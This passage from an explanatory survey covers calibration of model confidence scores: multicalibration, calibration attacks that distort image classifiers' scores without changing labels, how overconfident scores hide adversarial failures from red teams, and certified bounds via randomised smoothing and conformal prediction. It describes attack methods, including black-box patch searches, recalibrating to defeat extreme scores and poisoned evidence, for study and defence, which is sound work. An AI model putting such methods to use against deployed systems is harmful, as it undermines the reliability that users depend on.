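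The experiment covered only binary outcomes, such as a right or wrong answer, and left open-ended writing for later work. It also provides little evidence about the assistants most people use, since every model tested was a fairly small base model. In several families the field varied more as the models got larger, so bigger models may need local correction more, but results from models of this size can't establish that with much confidence. The method as tested also needs the hidden states, which outsiders can't access for closed models. Like any method that learns from labelled data, it can miss failures on inputs that are rare in that data, and Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues found that predictions on atypical inputs are more overconfident than others.

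### Multicalibration, for classes named in advance

Multicalibration is an older solution for cases where someone can name the input classes. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* out of concern for fairness. They worried that a bank's model could be calibrated for a disadvantaged community as a whole while giving everyone in it the same low score, including people who were very likely to repay a loan.

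A model is multicalibrated on a list of input classes if it is calibrated on all of them at the same time. For every class S on the list and every score p, with a tolerance α,

|P(answer right | score = p and input in S) − p| ≤ α

The definition lets a fraction α of each class break this rule. The classes may overlap, so one prompt can be both a request for a citation and a prompt in Spanish.

The usual algorithm corrects the scores by patching. It rounds the scores to a grid and computes the gap between accuracy and score for every combination of a class and a score level. It picks the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the data, and shifts all the scores in it by the gap. It repeats these steps until every class is within the tolerance.

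Suppose that 100 of the 500 citation requests in the earlier example are in Spanish, that the model got 40% of those right, and that all the other prompts are in English. The list of classes is capitals, citations and Spanish. The algorithm lowers the citation scores to 0.55 and raises the capitals scores to 0.85. It then lowers the Spanish scores from 0.55 to 0.40 to match the model's accuracy on those prompts. The 400 English citation requests still have a score of 0.55, but the model got 235 of them right, or 59%. The algorithm repeats its checks because of overlaps like this one, and here it has to patch the citations a second time, raising those 400 scores to 0.59.

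Detommaso and colleagues give a version that always stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds, where α is their tolerance for an average squared gap. For a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 400 rounds. To use the result on new inputs, the developer has to keep the patches and apply them in order. The original pseudocode leaves this out, according to *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), which stores the patches as a list of rules.

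The method can need a lot of labelled data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a number of labelled examples proportional to

log(number of classes) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

is enough, where γ is the share of the smallest class. Adding more classes costs little, because only the logarithm of their number matters. Halving the tolerance multiplies the requirement by about 45, and making the smallest class ten times rarer multiplies it by about 32. This is a worst-case guarantee, and it is too pessimistic to plan with. For a tolerance of 0.05 and a smallest class of 1%, the denominator alone brings it to more than ten billion examples.

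In theory, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that it can raise squared error by at most a small multiple of α, and that any large change it makes to the scores must be an improvement.

### When the patches are worth it

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested multicalibration algorithms on tables, images and text in more than 45,000 runs. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping classes, such as age groups or comments that mention a religion. For small neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration did not reduce the calibration error of the worst class. These networks were already well calibrated overall, and this mostly held within the classes too.

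Multicalibration helped a lot with models that started out badly calibrated, but isotonic regression often did nearly as well. On a medical-expenditure dataset, multicalibration cut the worst-class error of a simple naive Bayes model from 0.287 to 0.104, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.122. On images and text, the original multicalibration algorithm improved the worst class in five of six cases. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images, and from 0.06 to 0.043 for a text model that detects toxic comments, though isotonic regression lowered the latter to 0.032.

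The claim that patching doesn't reduce accuracy also didn't fully hold, because the model can't train on the labelled examples used for patching. On a set of mortgage applications, the setting that worked best for the worst class lowered accuracy by about 2%. Hansen and colleagues also found the algorithms very sensitive to their settings. They recommend trying ordinary recalibration first and then checking the worst class.

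How the classes were chosen probably explains the apparent conflict with the language-model results, where isotonic regression was not enough. If a model is overconfident on nearly everything, lowering all its scores also helps most demographic groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar deliberately searched for classes whose errors differ from the average, and such a correction fails on those classes.

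Prompts to a language model also don't come with ready-made classes, as loan applications do. Detommaso and colleagues created classes by clustering prompts with similar embeddings and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics. They also changed the algorithm to patch larger sets of answers and to stop when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

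In their tests on four models, most of the average improvement on MMLU came from ordinary recalibration, and using the classes added only a little. The average Brier score was 0.305 before any correction. A method similar to Platt scaling, which ignores the classes, lowered it to 0.228, and the improved multicalibration algorithm lowered it to 0.225. The original patching algorithm only reached 0.252 because it overfitted. The best result, 0.224, came from a much simpler method, a single logistic regression on the score and the class memberships.

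*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses the model's reasoning to try to build better classes, though it also cites evidence that training can encourage models to conceal information. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) finds that weak labels, which are cheaper than clean ones, can sometimes be used for the correction.

### Adding a red team's finding to the list

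If a red team finds a class of inputs that the model handles badly, it can have that class added to the list, so that the next round of patching lowers the model's confidence scores on it. This works only if software can recognise the class at run time from the prompt, the answer or other available information. Language is easy to recognise. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that English-aligned models such as Llama 3 stay calibrated only for English, and one of its corrections uses the language to choose which of the model's layers to take the confidence from. Software could probably recognise requests for academic citations too.

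A red team has to describe what the failures it finds have in common without mentioning that the model failed. "Questions that the model gets wrong" fits every failure but is not a usable class. Hansen and colleagues point out that one can define such a class for any imperfect model, and that calibrating on it may amount to demanding a perfect model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make a similar point with a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on eight, it makes no sense to complain that the forecast was too high for the two dry days, because nobody could have told them apart from the other eight beforehand.

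A detector that recognizes a weak class of prompts only fairly well corrects only part of the model's overconfidence. Suppose a model is right on 60% of prompts in the weak class and 98% of all others, and that the class makes up 200 of 10,000 prompts. The detector flags 180 of the 200, but also 196 ordinary prompts. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to whether the model's answers are right, the model gets about 300 of the 376 flagged prompts right. The corrected score for flagged prompts is therefore 0.80, which is still 20 points too high for the weak class. The 20 weak-class prompts that the detector missed keep a score of about 0.98.

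The class also needs enough labelled cases, and the red team's list of failures isn't a suitable sample. If the team tried 400 citation requests and reported the 30 that failed, accuracy is zero on the reported prompts but 92.5% on all 400. Someone has to collect prompts from the class, whether or not the model got them right, and label them. Patching also needs cases at each score level. A margin of 10 percentage points takes about 90 cases per level, so five levels would take around 450. Hansen and colleagues left out classes below 0.5% of the data because the algorithms tend to overfit on them. A good detector makes collection much cheaper because it can pick relevant prompts out of ordinary traffic before anyone pays for labels.

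Local recalibration works without naming the class, but it reacts slowly to a few new examples. If the neighbours in a region have a total weight of 20 and an average residual of zero, adding one failure with a score of 0.9 at the region's centre moves the estimate by only about −0.04. Adding dozens of failures without also adding the successes would move it too far.

When the recalibrated score is still too low to be useful, the developer can send the recognised prompts to a different model. Tosh and Hsu give a simple algorithm for building such a system as a list of rules, each assigning a named class to one of several predictors.

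None of this is secure against a deliberate attacker. Detommaso and colleagues state that their guarantees cover prompts distributed like the calibration data but not adversarially generated ones. An attacker who learns that citation requests now get low scores could phrase a request so that the detector misses it, or look for a weakness that isn't on the list.

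## Temperature scaling of image and text classifiers before and after an attack

The calibration attacks of Obadinma and colleagues distort a model's confidence scores without changing its predicted labels. On CIFAR-100 photographs, they raised the ECE of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, from 0.052 to 0.606. Accuracy stayed at 88.1%, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attack.

The main attack needs no access to the model's internals. It changes a random square patch of the image, by at most 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and reads the model's new output probabilities. If the score has moved in the intended direction and the label is the same, it keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another patch. The attack can make up to 1,000 tries, but the median was about 42.

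### Four ways to distort the scores

The attack has four forms, which differ in where they push the scores. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | What it does to the scores | Average score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | Lowers each score until the top label barely beats the second | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | Raises each score towards 1 | 0.996 | 0.124 |
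| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers the scores of right answers and raises those of wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | Moves each score towards a random target | 0.514 | 0.558 |

The maximum miscalibration attack damages calibration the most. In the worst case, every wrong answer would get a confidence score of 1 and every right answer would get 1/K, the lowest possible top score with K labels. The ECE would then be 1 − accuracy/K, or 0.991 here. The attacker must know the right answers to choose which scores to raise. An attacker who doesn't know them can still lower every score, which produced an ECE of 0.540.

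An underconfidence attack can raise calibration error more in a more accurate model. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a perfect attack brings the expected calibration error (ECE) to accuracy − 1/K, where K is the number of labels. With 100 labels, the ECE would be 0.87 for a model with 88% accuracy and 0.59 for one with 60% accuracy.

Raising every score barely changes the ECE of an accurate model, because a model whose scores are all near 1 has an ECE close to its error rate. On German traffic signs, the overconfidence attack raised ResNet-50's average score to 0.998, but the ECE only rose from 0.019 to 0.029. On CIFAR-100, the attack lowered the ECE of a Vision Transformer, another kind of image network, from 0.064 to 0.043, because that model had been underconfident. The attack is dangerous despite these small ECEs, because people who check only the low-scoring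 answers will miss a misread stop sign with a score of 0.99.

Lowering a score is also easier than raising it. From a starting score of about 0.9, lowering ResNet-50's score by at least 0.1 took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it to about 0.99 took 36.5.

Tools that detect altered images do worse on these attacks than on ordinary ones. The detector SpectralDefense separated ordinary adversarial examples from clean CIFAR-100 images perfectly, with an AUC of 1. For the overconfidence attack, its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, and another detector's was 0.78.

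Keeping a model secret only partly protects it. Images altered to attack a Vision Transformer also raised ResNet-50's ECE from 0.051 to 0.104, or to 0.196 when the researchers used the Vision Transformer's internals to build the attack. Surprisingly, the maximum miscalibration attack did less damage to ResNet-50 when it used the model's own internals, raising the ECE to only 0.187. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the restrictions they added to keep the label from changing, so a better-designed attack would probably do more damage.

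### How the corrections held up

The researchers then ran the maximum miscalibration attack on models with various corrections and defences. The table shows a selection for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Correction or defence | Accuracy | ECE on clean images | ECE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Spline calibration | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 |
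| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Misleading the attacker's search (AAA) | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling helped on clean images but not under attack. The evaluator picks the temperature on clean images, and the attack then changes the raw outputs that the temperature divides. In the earlier example, raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 gave a score of 0.94. If an attack changes them to 1.1, 1 and 0, the label stays the same but the score falls to 0.45. A temperature of 2, which might suit an overconfident model, lowers it further to 0.40. Restoring the score to 0.94 would take a temperature of about 0.036, which would push nearly every clean score to 1.

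ResNet-50 was somewhat overconfident before the attack, so temperature scaling would have lowered its scores. This may be why the scaled model did slightly worse under attack than the unscaled one.

Spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve to the scores, had the lowest ECE on clean images and the highest under attack. It was much steadier for a Vision Transformer on Caltech-101, another photo collection, where the ECE rose only from 0.035 to 0.071.

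A version of temperature scaling that picks a separate temperature for each image did little better than the ordinary one, with an ECE of 0.617 under attack, even though the researchers had fitted it on attacked images as well as clean ones. They think it had trouble identifying the kind of attack.

Adversarial training lowered the ECE under attack to 0.431, but it also lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. Training on the calibration attacks lowered both by less.

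The most robust models had the worst calibration on clean data. Obadinma and colleagues tested three models from the top of a public leaderboard for resistance to ordinary attacks. The highest-ranked was 69.0% accurate, with an ECE of 0.137 on clean images and 0.248 under attack. Another was 62.2% accurate, with an ECE of 0.190 on clean images and 0.209 under attack. Its calibration hardly changed under attack but was poor to begin with. By a simple weighted average of its clean and attacked figures, this model has a lower ECE than temperature scaling only when attackers have altered more than about a quarter of all images, and even then it gets far more labels wrong.

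### Compression scaling

Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling specifically for calibration attacks. It squeezes the scores into the top of the range, on the theory that an accurate model's scores should mostly be high. The method divides the range of scores into a few equal bins and maps each bin to a narrower one near 1:

new score = m′ + (old score − m) × w′ / w

Here m and w are the lower end and width of the old bin, and m′ and w′ are those of the new one. The method finds a temperature for each image that produces the new score, so the label doesn't change. In a simple version, three equal bins between 0 and 1 map to three equal bins between 0.8 and 1. The formula then reduces to 0.8 + 0.2 × old score, so 0.45 becomes 0.89 and 0.95 becomes 0.99.

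This assumes that the model is accurate, that the attack has mostly lowered its scores, and that wrong answers tend to keep low scores because raising scores is harder than lowering them. The last assumption fails if the attack raises the scores of wrong answers. Suppose a model labels 88 of 100 images correctly, and an attack moves the scores of the right answers to 0.45 and those of the wrong ones to 0.95.

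| Scores | Right answers | Wrong answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the attack | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| After simple compression scaling | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.88 for every image | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.11 |

These invented scores give ECEs close to the measured 0.606 and 0.218. Compression scaling removes most of the calibration error, but the wrong answers still have the highest scores, so someone who checks the lowest-scoring tenth of the answers will find no errors. Giving every image a score of 0.88 would do better on both measures, and an attack that leaves the labels unchanged couldn't alter that result. A low ECE under attack is therefore weak evidence that the scores are useful.

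Compression scaling would also mislead people about a less accurate model. The simple version gives no score below 0.8, so a model that is right 60% of the time would be overconfident by at least 20 percentage points. Even with an accurate model, some low scores are justified, such as a 0.3 for the label of a badly blurred photograph, which the simple version would raise to 0.86.

On clean images, the simple version would raise ResNet-50's average score from 0.916 to about 0.98, well above its accuracy. The measured clean ECE of 0.051 suggests that the researchers' tuned version raised scores less, though it was still worse than temperature scaling. Under attack, compression scaling had the lowest ECE in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The researchers used only one type of attack, so it is unclear how the method would perform against an adaptive attack. Unlike some other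 methods, it also does not guarantee any limit on the distortion.

### Later tests on other kinds of model

Dang and colleagues tested similar attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as bank accounts linked by payments. The attacker could only add or remove links to the item under attack. On PubMed, a set of medical papers linked by citations, the ECE with temperature scaling was 0.055 on clean data and 0.135 under an underconfidence attack. On Cora, another citation network, the figures were 0.045 and 0.089. The attacks did much less damage on these networks than on images.

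One correction held up well in these tests, with its ECE rising by at most about 0.012 on the four main datasets. It changes how much weight the model gives to each link, so it works only for data with links.

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) found that good calibration on clean inputs did not hold when an attacker inserted misleading content. It tested four setups of models that choose actions without reasoning first, all with an ECE below 4% on clean inputs. In one case, poisoned evidence lowered accuracy to 37% while average confidence was still 76%. Unlike a calibration attack, this attack also changed the answers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) warns that recalibrating stated confidence without considering such attacks can't ensure good calibration on all realistic inputs.

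### Setting confidence during training

Attacks can also help a developer set a model's confidence on ordinary images. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how small a change to each test image was enough to make the model switch labels, then divided the images into ten equal groups by the size of this change. The model was generally most overconfident on the images easiest to attack, though the easiest group on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, was an exception. The model's ECE was close to zero on the hardest images.

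An image that is easy to attack lies close to the boundary between two labels, so the model should be less sure of it. Qin and colleagues taught the model this through label smoothing. Normally, training asks for a probability of 1 on the right label. Label smoothing asks for a little less and spreads the rest evenly:

target for the right label = 1 − ε + ε/K

With ten labels and ε = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the right label and 0.01 for each of the others. Qin and colleagues used a different ε for each group of training images, depending on how easy the images were to attack. After each round of training, they compared confidence and accuracy on a matching group of validation images and adjusted the target:

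new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

If the model is 90% confident but 75% accurate on a group, and α is 0.1, the target falls by 0.015. Sorting the training images by the model's confidence alone would not work, because a model can easily memorise these images and give nearly all of them a confidence close to 1.

Qin and colleagues reported that their method calibrated models better than earlier kinds of label smoothing, especially on data that differed from the training data. But they used attacks only to find the hard cases, and did not design the method to stop an attacker from distorting the scores.

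More recent methods also vary how much they soften each example's label, but they choose the amount in other ways. *FedLAS* (2026) uses the size of the model's internal features and corrects both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that training a model by learning a distribution over its parameters has a similar effect by itself, which may make a separate smoothing step unnecessary. Neither result establishes whether ease of attack is still a good guide for newer models.

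Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained the model to have low confidence on attacked images so that it could reject them. Ordinary adversarial training asks for high confidence in the right label on attacked images, but only for changes up to a certain size. Attackers can often succeed by going slightly beyond it. Stutz and colleagues instead lowered the target as the change grew:

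target for the right label = λ + (1 − λ)/K, with λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰

Here d is the largest change to any pixel and ε is the largest change used in training. (This ε is unrelated to the one in label smoothing.) With ten labels, the target is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 for a change one tenth of the maximum, and 0.1 at the maximum, which is the same as guessing. The hope is that the model will also have low confidence on larger changes and on kinds of attack not used in training.

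In use, each model rejects any image with a confidence score below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set each model's threshold to keep 99% of the clean images it labels correctly. The table gives the error rate on attacked images that could get past the threshold.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, same attack as in training | 56.0% | 39.1% |
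| House numbers, twice the pixel change | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| House numbers, different limit on the total change | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, same attack as in training | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, twice the pixel change | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, different limit on the total change | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The method clearly helped against the unfamiliar kind of attack, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it did little or nothing against the other two. It reduced accuracy on clean images less than ordinary adversarial training did. Before any rejections, its error rate on clean CIFAR-10 photographs was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for ordinary adversarial training and 8.3% for normal training.

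These tests used adaptive attacks, which searched for wrong labels with high scores because the model would reject low-scoring predictions. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks from many starting points and kept the worst result for each image. On the house numbers, this gave the 39.1% error rate, compared with 23.6% for the strongest single run. A less thorough red team would therefore have made the defence look much better than it was.

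These tests count rejecting an attacked image as a success, but sometimes rejection is what the attacker wants. A car that rejects an image of an altered stop sign, for example, still hasn't read the sign. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, make a related criticism, that this kind of training neglects underconfidence. They altered a photograph of a Samoyed so that an image network still named the breed correctly but its score fell from 40.1% to 2.3%. They propose training on such images too. The tables comparing their method with others are blank in their draft, so it is hard to say how well it works.

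Other recent results cast doubt on the confidence scores of adversarially trained models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that adversarial training improves calibration, with an average ECE of 0.088 for robust models and 0.272 for standard ones, but only for a narrow set of models similar to those in the original study. Across a broad and varied set, adversarial training made calibration worse. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes an adversarially trained model that seemed robust to standard attacks but did worse under attacks aimed at its uncertainty.

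### Extreme scores that hide failures

Bad calibration can also make a model look safer than it is. Many attacks on text classifiers change a word or a few letters, check whether the model's score has dropped, and build on the changes that lowered it most. If the score is always almost exactly 1, the attacker can't tell which changes are helping.

Suppose a classifier has two labels, and the raw output for its chosen label is 6 higher than for the other. Its score is 0.998. Changing one word reduces the difference to 5 and the score to 0.993, so the attacker can see that the change helped and keep going. With a temperature of 0.1, both scores are so close to 1 that a computer will normally store them as exactly 1. The change still brings the text just as close to the other label, but the attacker can no longer see this from the score.

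Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They first used temperature to push the model's scores towards 1 or towards 0.5, which doesn't change any labels. They then attacked the model by altering individual letters in the reviews, and measured its accuracy on the altered text. Finally, they recalibrated a copy of the model and repeated the attack.

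| Model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy when the attacker recalibrates first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20.1% | |
| Same classifier, scores near 1 | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Same classifier, scores near 0.5 | 32.2% | 31.5% |
| Classifier with a recent form of adversarial training | 66.7% | 22.9% |

Although the two classifiers give the same label to every possible text, the one with scores near 1 seemed three times as accurate under attack as the ordinary one. Any altered review misclassified by one is also misclassified by the other, but the attack on the classifier with scores near 1 failed to find most of these reviews.

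The adversarially trained classifier had the same problem by accident. A training step that rescales the model's updates had raised its average confidence score on clean reviews to 99.97%, compared with 97.08% for the ordinary classifier. Its accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% to 22.9% once the attacker recalibrated the scores, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the extreme scores. Adding the same step to other training methods had a similar effect.

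To get around the extreme scores, the attacker needs the model's raw outputs and some reviews with known labels. The attacker fits a temperature on those reviews, searches for adversarial examples using the rescaled scores, and submits them to the original model. This didn't work for the classifier with scores near 0.5, so Raina and colleagues also searched directly for the temperature that made the attack most effective, which lowered that classifier's accuracy to 22.0%. This second method takes longer and requires many similar queries, so a company that offers the model online is more likely to notice and block it.

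Training at a high temperature gave a real but modest improvement in robustness. The high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and the model compensates by moving its raw outputs further apart, so an attacker has to change more to make it switch labels. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under the letter attack rose from 21.1% to 35.2%, even when the attacker recalibrated first. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by one percentage point. Raina and colleagues tested only models built for classification, so it is less clear how much these results apply to large models that generate text.

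The AAA defence in the image experiment deserves some suspicion for the same reason. It slightly changes the model's outputs to misdirect the attacker's search, which may do little against an attacker who builds the altered images using another model.

### When to calibrate and when to attack

If an attack relies on a model's confidence scores, the developer should rescale them to a sensible range before red teaming. Otherwise the red team may miss failures that a real attacker would find by simply changing the temperature. The red team can rescale the scores on its own copy of the model, so the scores users see needn't change. Rescaling matters less for people who judge only the model's final answers.

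Temperature scaling doesn't change any labels, so it can't make a model harder to fool. If a red team finds fewer wrong answers after a developer changes only the temperature, the red team's search has become less effective. The same problem can distort comparisons between an old model and a retrained one. Raina and colleagues recommend adjusting the temperature in every test of robustness.

Trying the old adversarial examples on a retrained model is easy and worth doing, but passing this test is weak evidence that the model is robust. Examples built on the ordinary classifier lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained one, but by less than attacks with an adjusted temperature did.

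Calibrating only before an attack is not enough, because the image experiment shows that confidence scores that are good on clean data can become very bad under attack. The developer should measure calibration again on the attacked inputs, correct the scores or the model, and then test the corrected version with attacks that distort the scores as well as attacks that change the labels.

Fitting one temperature to the red team's inputs would usually be a mistake, because a temperature that works for attacked inputs can badly miscalibrate the scores on clean ones.

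## Confidence bounds that hold under attack

The calibration error measured under attack depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack may produce a larger error. Certification avoids this problem by proving a limit on how much any input change up to a given size can alter a model's output, including changes that nobody has thought of.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is a common way to get such limits for large models.

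1. Make many copies of the input image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and average the scores for each label. These averages replace the model's usual scores.
3. Calculate how far the averages could move if someone changed the original image slightly.

The last step is possible because two nearly identical images have nearly the same range of noisy copies. The classifier's score for a single image can jump when a few pixels change, but the average over the noisy copies moves only gradually. If a label's average is p, then after any change of size up to R it still lies between

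Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 0.5, an average of 0.9 stays between 0.78 and 0.96 for R = 0.25, and between 0.61 and 0.99 for R = 0.5. A label whose average is above 0.5 ranks above all the others, so this label stays on top up to R = 0.64. The formula does not depend on how the classifier works, so an outsider can apply it without access to the model's internals.

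The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. A change of size 0.25 could alter one value by 0.25 or all of them by about 0.0045, roughly one of the 255 brightness steps on a computer screen. The calibration attacks in the previous section could alter each value by 0.05. Altering all 3,072 values by that much is a change of size 2.8, far larger than most of the limits below.

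More noise narrows the limits but makes the images harder to classify. The evaluator also can't calculate the exact averages, so they have to run the model on many noisy copies, estimate the averages from the results, and widen the limits to allow for sampling error.

### A worst case for calibration

Limits on individual scores do not show how badly calibrated a model could become overall. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) give the example of a lender that uses confidence scores to price loans. The lender could know the limit on each customer's score without knowing how wrong its estimate of total risk could be. Emde and colleagues therefore look for the worst Brier score and the worst ECE on a whole test set when an attacker can change every input by up to R.

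The Brier score is the easier of the two. The attacker does the most damage by pushing the score of every right answer to its lower limit and the score of every wrong answer to its upper limit:

worst Brier score = (1/N) × [Σ over right answers (1 − lower limit)² + Σ over wrong answers (upper limit)²]

Suppose a model gives ten images a score of 0.9 and gets nine right. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.09. If the guarantee keeps each score between 0.78 and 0.96 under attack, the worst possible Brier score is 0.136, which occurs when the nine right answers score 0.78 and the wrong one scores 0.96. The ECE is then 0.29. Even with this guarantee, changes that are hard to see could make a perfectly calibrated model very badly calibrated.

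Those extreme scores do not always give the worst ECE, because errors in the same bin can cancel out. Take one right answer with limits of 0.62 and 0.68, one wrong answer with limits of 0.50 and 0.69, and bins 0.1 wide. The extreme scores are 0.62 and 0.69, which share a bin, so the ECE is only 0.155. If the attacker lowers the wrong answer's score to just under 0.6, the two answers fall in different bins and the ECE rises to 0.49.

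The attacker therefore has to choose the bins and the scores together. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It maximises

(1/N) × Σₘ |Σₙ aₙₘ (cₙ − zₙₘ)|

Here aₙₘ is 1 if image n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise, cₙ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and zₙₘ is the image's score in that bin. Each image goes into exactly one bin, and its score must lie within both the bin and the limits from smoothing.

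Their solver takes minutes but may miss the true maximum, so it gives an estimate of the worst ECE, not a proven bound. Emde and colleagues call this estimate approximate. The Brier bound is proven, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Both figures cover only images whose label provably can't change at that R.

Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at R = 0.25, models with little noise had a worst-case Brier score about twice their ordinary one. With heavy noise the increase was less than half, but those models did worse when the changes to the image were small.

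They also propose adversarial calibration training. For each batch of images, this method finds small changes that make either the Brier score or the ECE as bad as possible, then trains the model to label the changed images correctly. They applied it for ten rounds to models that had already had ordinary adversarial training. The table shows the estimated worst ECE on CIFAR-10.

| R | Accuracy that holds under attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Training against the worst Brier score | Training against the worst ECE |
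|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.521 | 0.471 |

The new training clearly helped at the two larger sizes and made little difference at the smaller ones. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the researchers tried 16 settings for each version and reported the best. But they found that more ordinary adversarial training did not achieve the same calibration. On ImageNet the improvement was only 1–2%.

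Even the best of these figures are not very reassuring. At R = 0.5, a developer could promise only that confidence would be wrong by no more than about 41 percentage points on average. The figure of 0.10 at R = 0.05 is more useful, but a change of size 0.05 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph alters each value by less than a quarter of one brightness step. These figures describe the worst case, and real attacks may do less damage.

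### Sets of answers with a guarantee

With conformal prediction, the model returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The evaluator needs some held-out images with known labels.

Suppose an evaluator has 19 images whose right labels are known. The evaluator sorts the scores that the model gave to the right label of each image. The two lowest are 0.03 and 0.12, and the evaluator uses 0.12 as the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every label with a score of at least 0.12. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right label is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places before, between and after the 19 sorted scores. In 18 of those places it is above 0.12, so the set contains the right label 90% of the time.

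If the scores for a new photograph are 0.55 for fox, 0.30 for dog, 0.10 for cat and 0.05 for wolf, the set contains fox and dog. A clearer photograph with a score of 0.97 for dog gives a set containing only dog. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, because a model that gives low scores to the right labels gets a lower threshold and therefore larger sets.

An attacker breaks the guarantee by changing the new image, because it then no longer resembles the held-out ones. If the photograph shows a dog, the attacker only has to push the score for "dog" from 0.30 to below 0.12. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) tested such attacks in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, using sets meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. Under attack, the sets contained it 27% of the time on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet.

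Their solution combines the sets with randomised smoothing. Smoothing limits how far an attack can lower a label's score, and the evaluator lowers the threshold by the same amount. With σ = 0.25 and changes of up to 0.125, a threshold of 0.12 becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.12) − 0.5), or about 0.047. Any label above 0.12 before the attack stays above 0.047 after it. If the scores in the example are averages over noisy copies, the set now contains all four animals.

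On attacked images, smoothing alone raised coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label, to between 86% and 89%. Lowering the threshold as well raised it to slightly above 90% but made the sets larger.

### Making the sets small enough to use

Yan, Romano and Weng pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) that the 2022 guarantee assumed exact averages, while the method estimated them from at most a few hundred noisy copies. Adding an allowance for the sampling error made the guarantee sound, but the sets then contained every label (10 on CIFAR-10, 100 on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on ImageNet), so they gave no information about any image.

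This is because the allowance in the example, with 256 copies, is about 0.12 in each direction, as large as the threshold itself. Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by rescaling the scores so that lowering the threshold lets in fewer labels, and by training some of the classifiers to produce smaller sets. On ImageNet they also used a tighter allowance for sampling error. The average set shrank to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10, 18 on CIFAR-100 and 59 on ImageNet.

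More recent methods mostly reduce the computation needed. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) counts how many noisy copies give a label a score above a cutoff, instead of averaging the scores. A count of yes-or-no results has a smaller sampling error, so about 150 copies of a CIFAR-10 image are enough to keep the prediction sets small, while earlier methods needed around 10,000.

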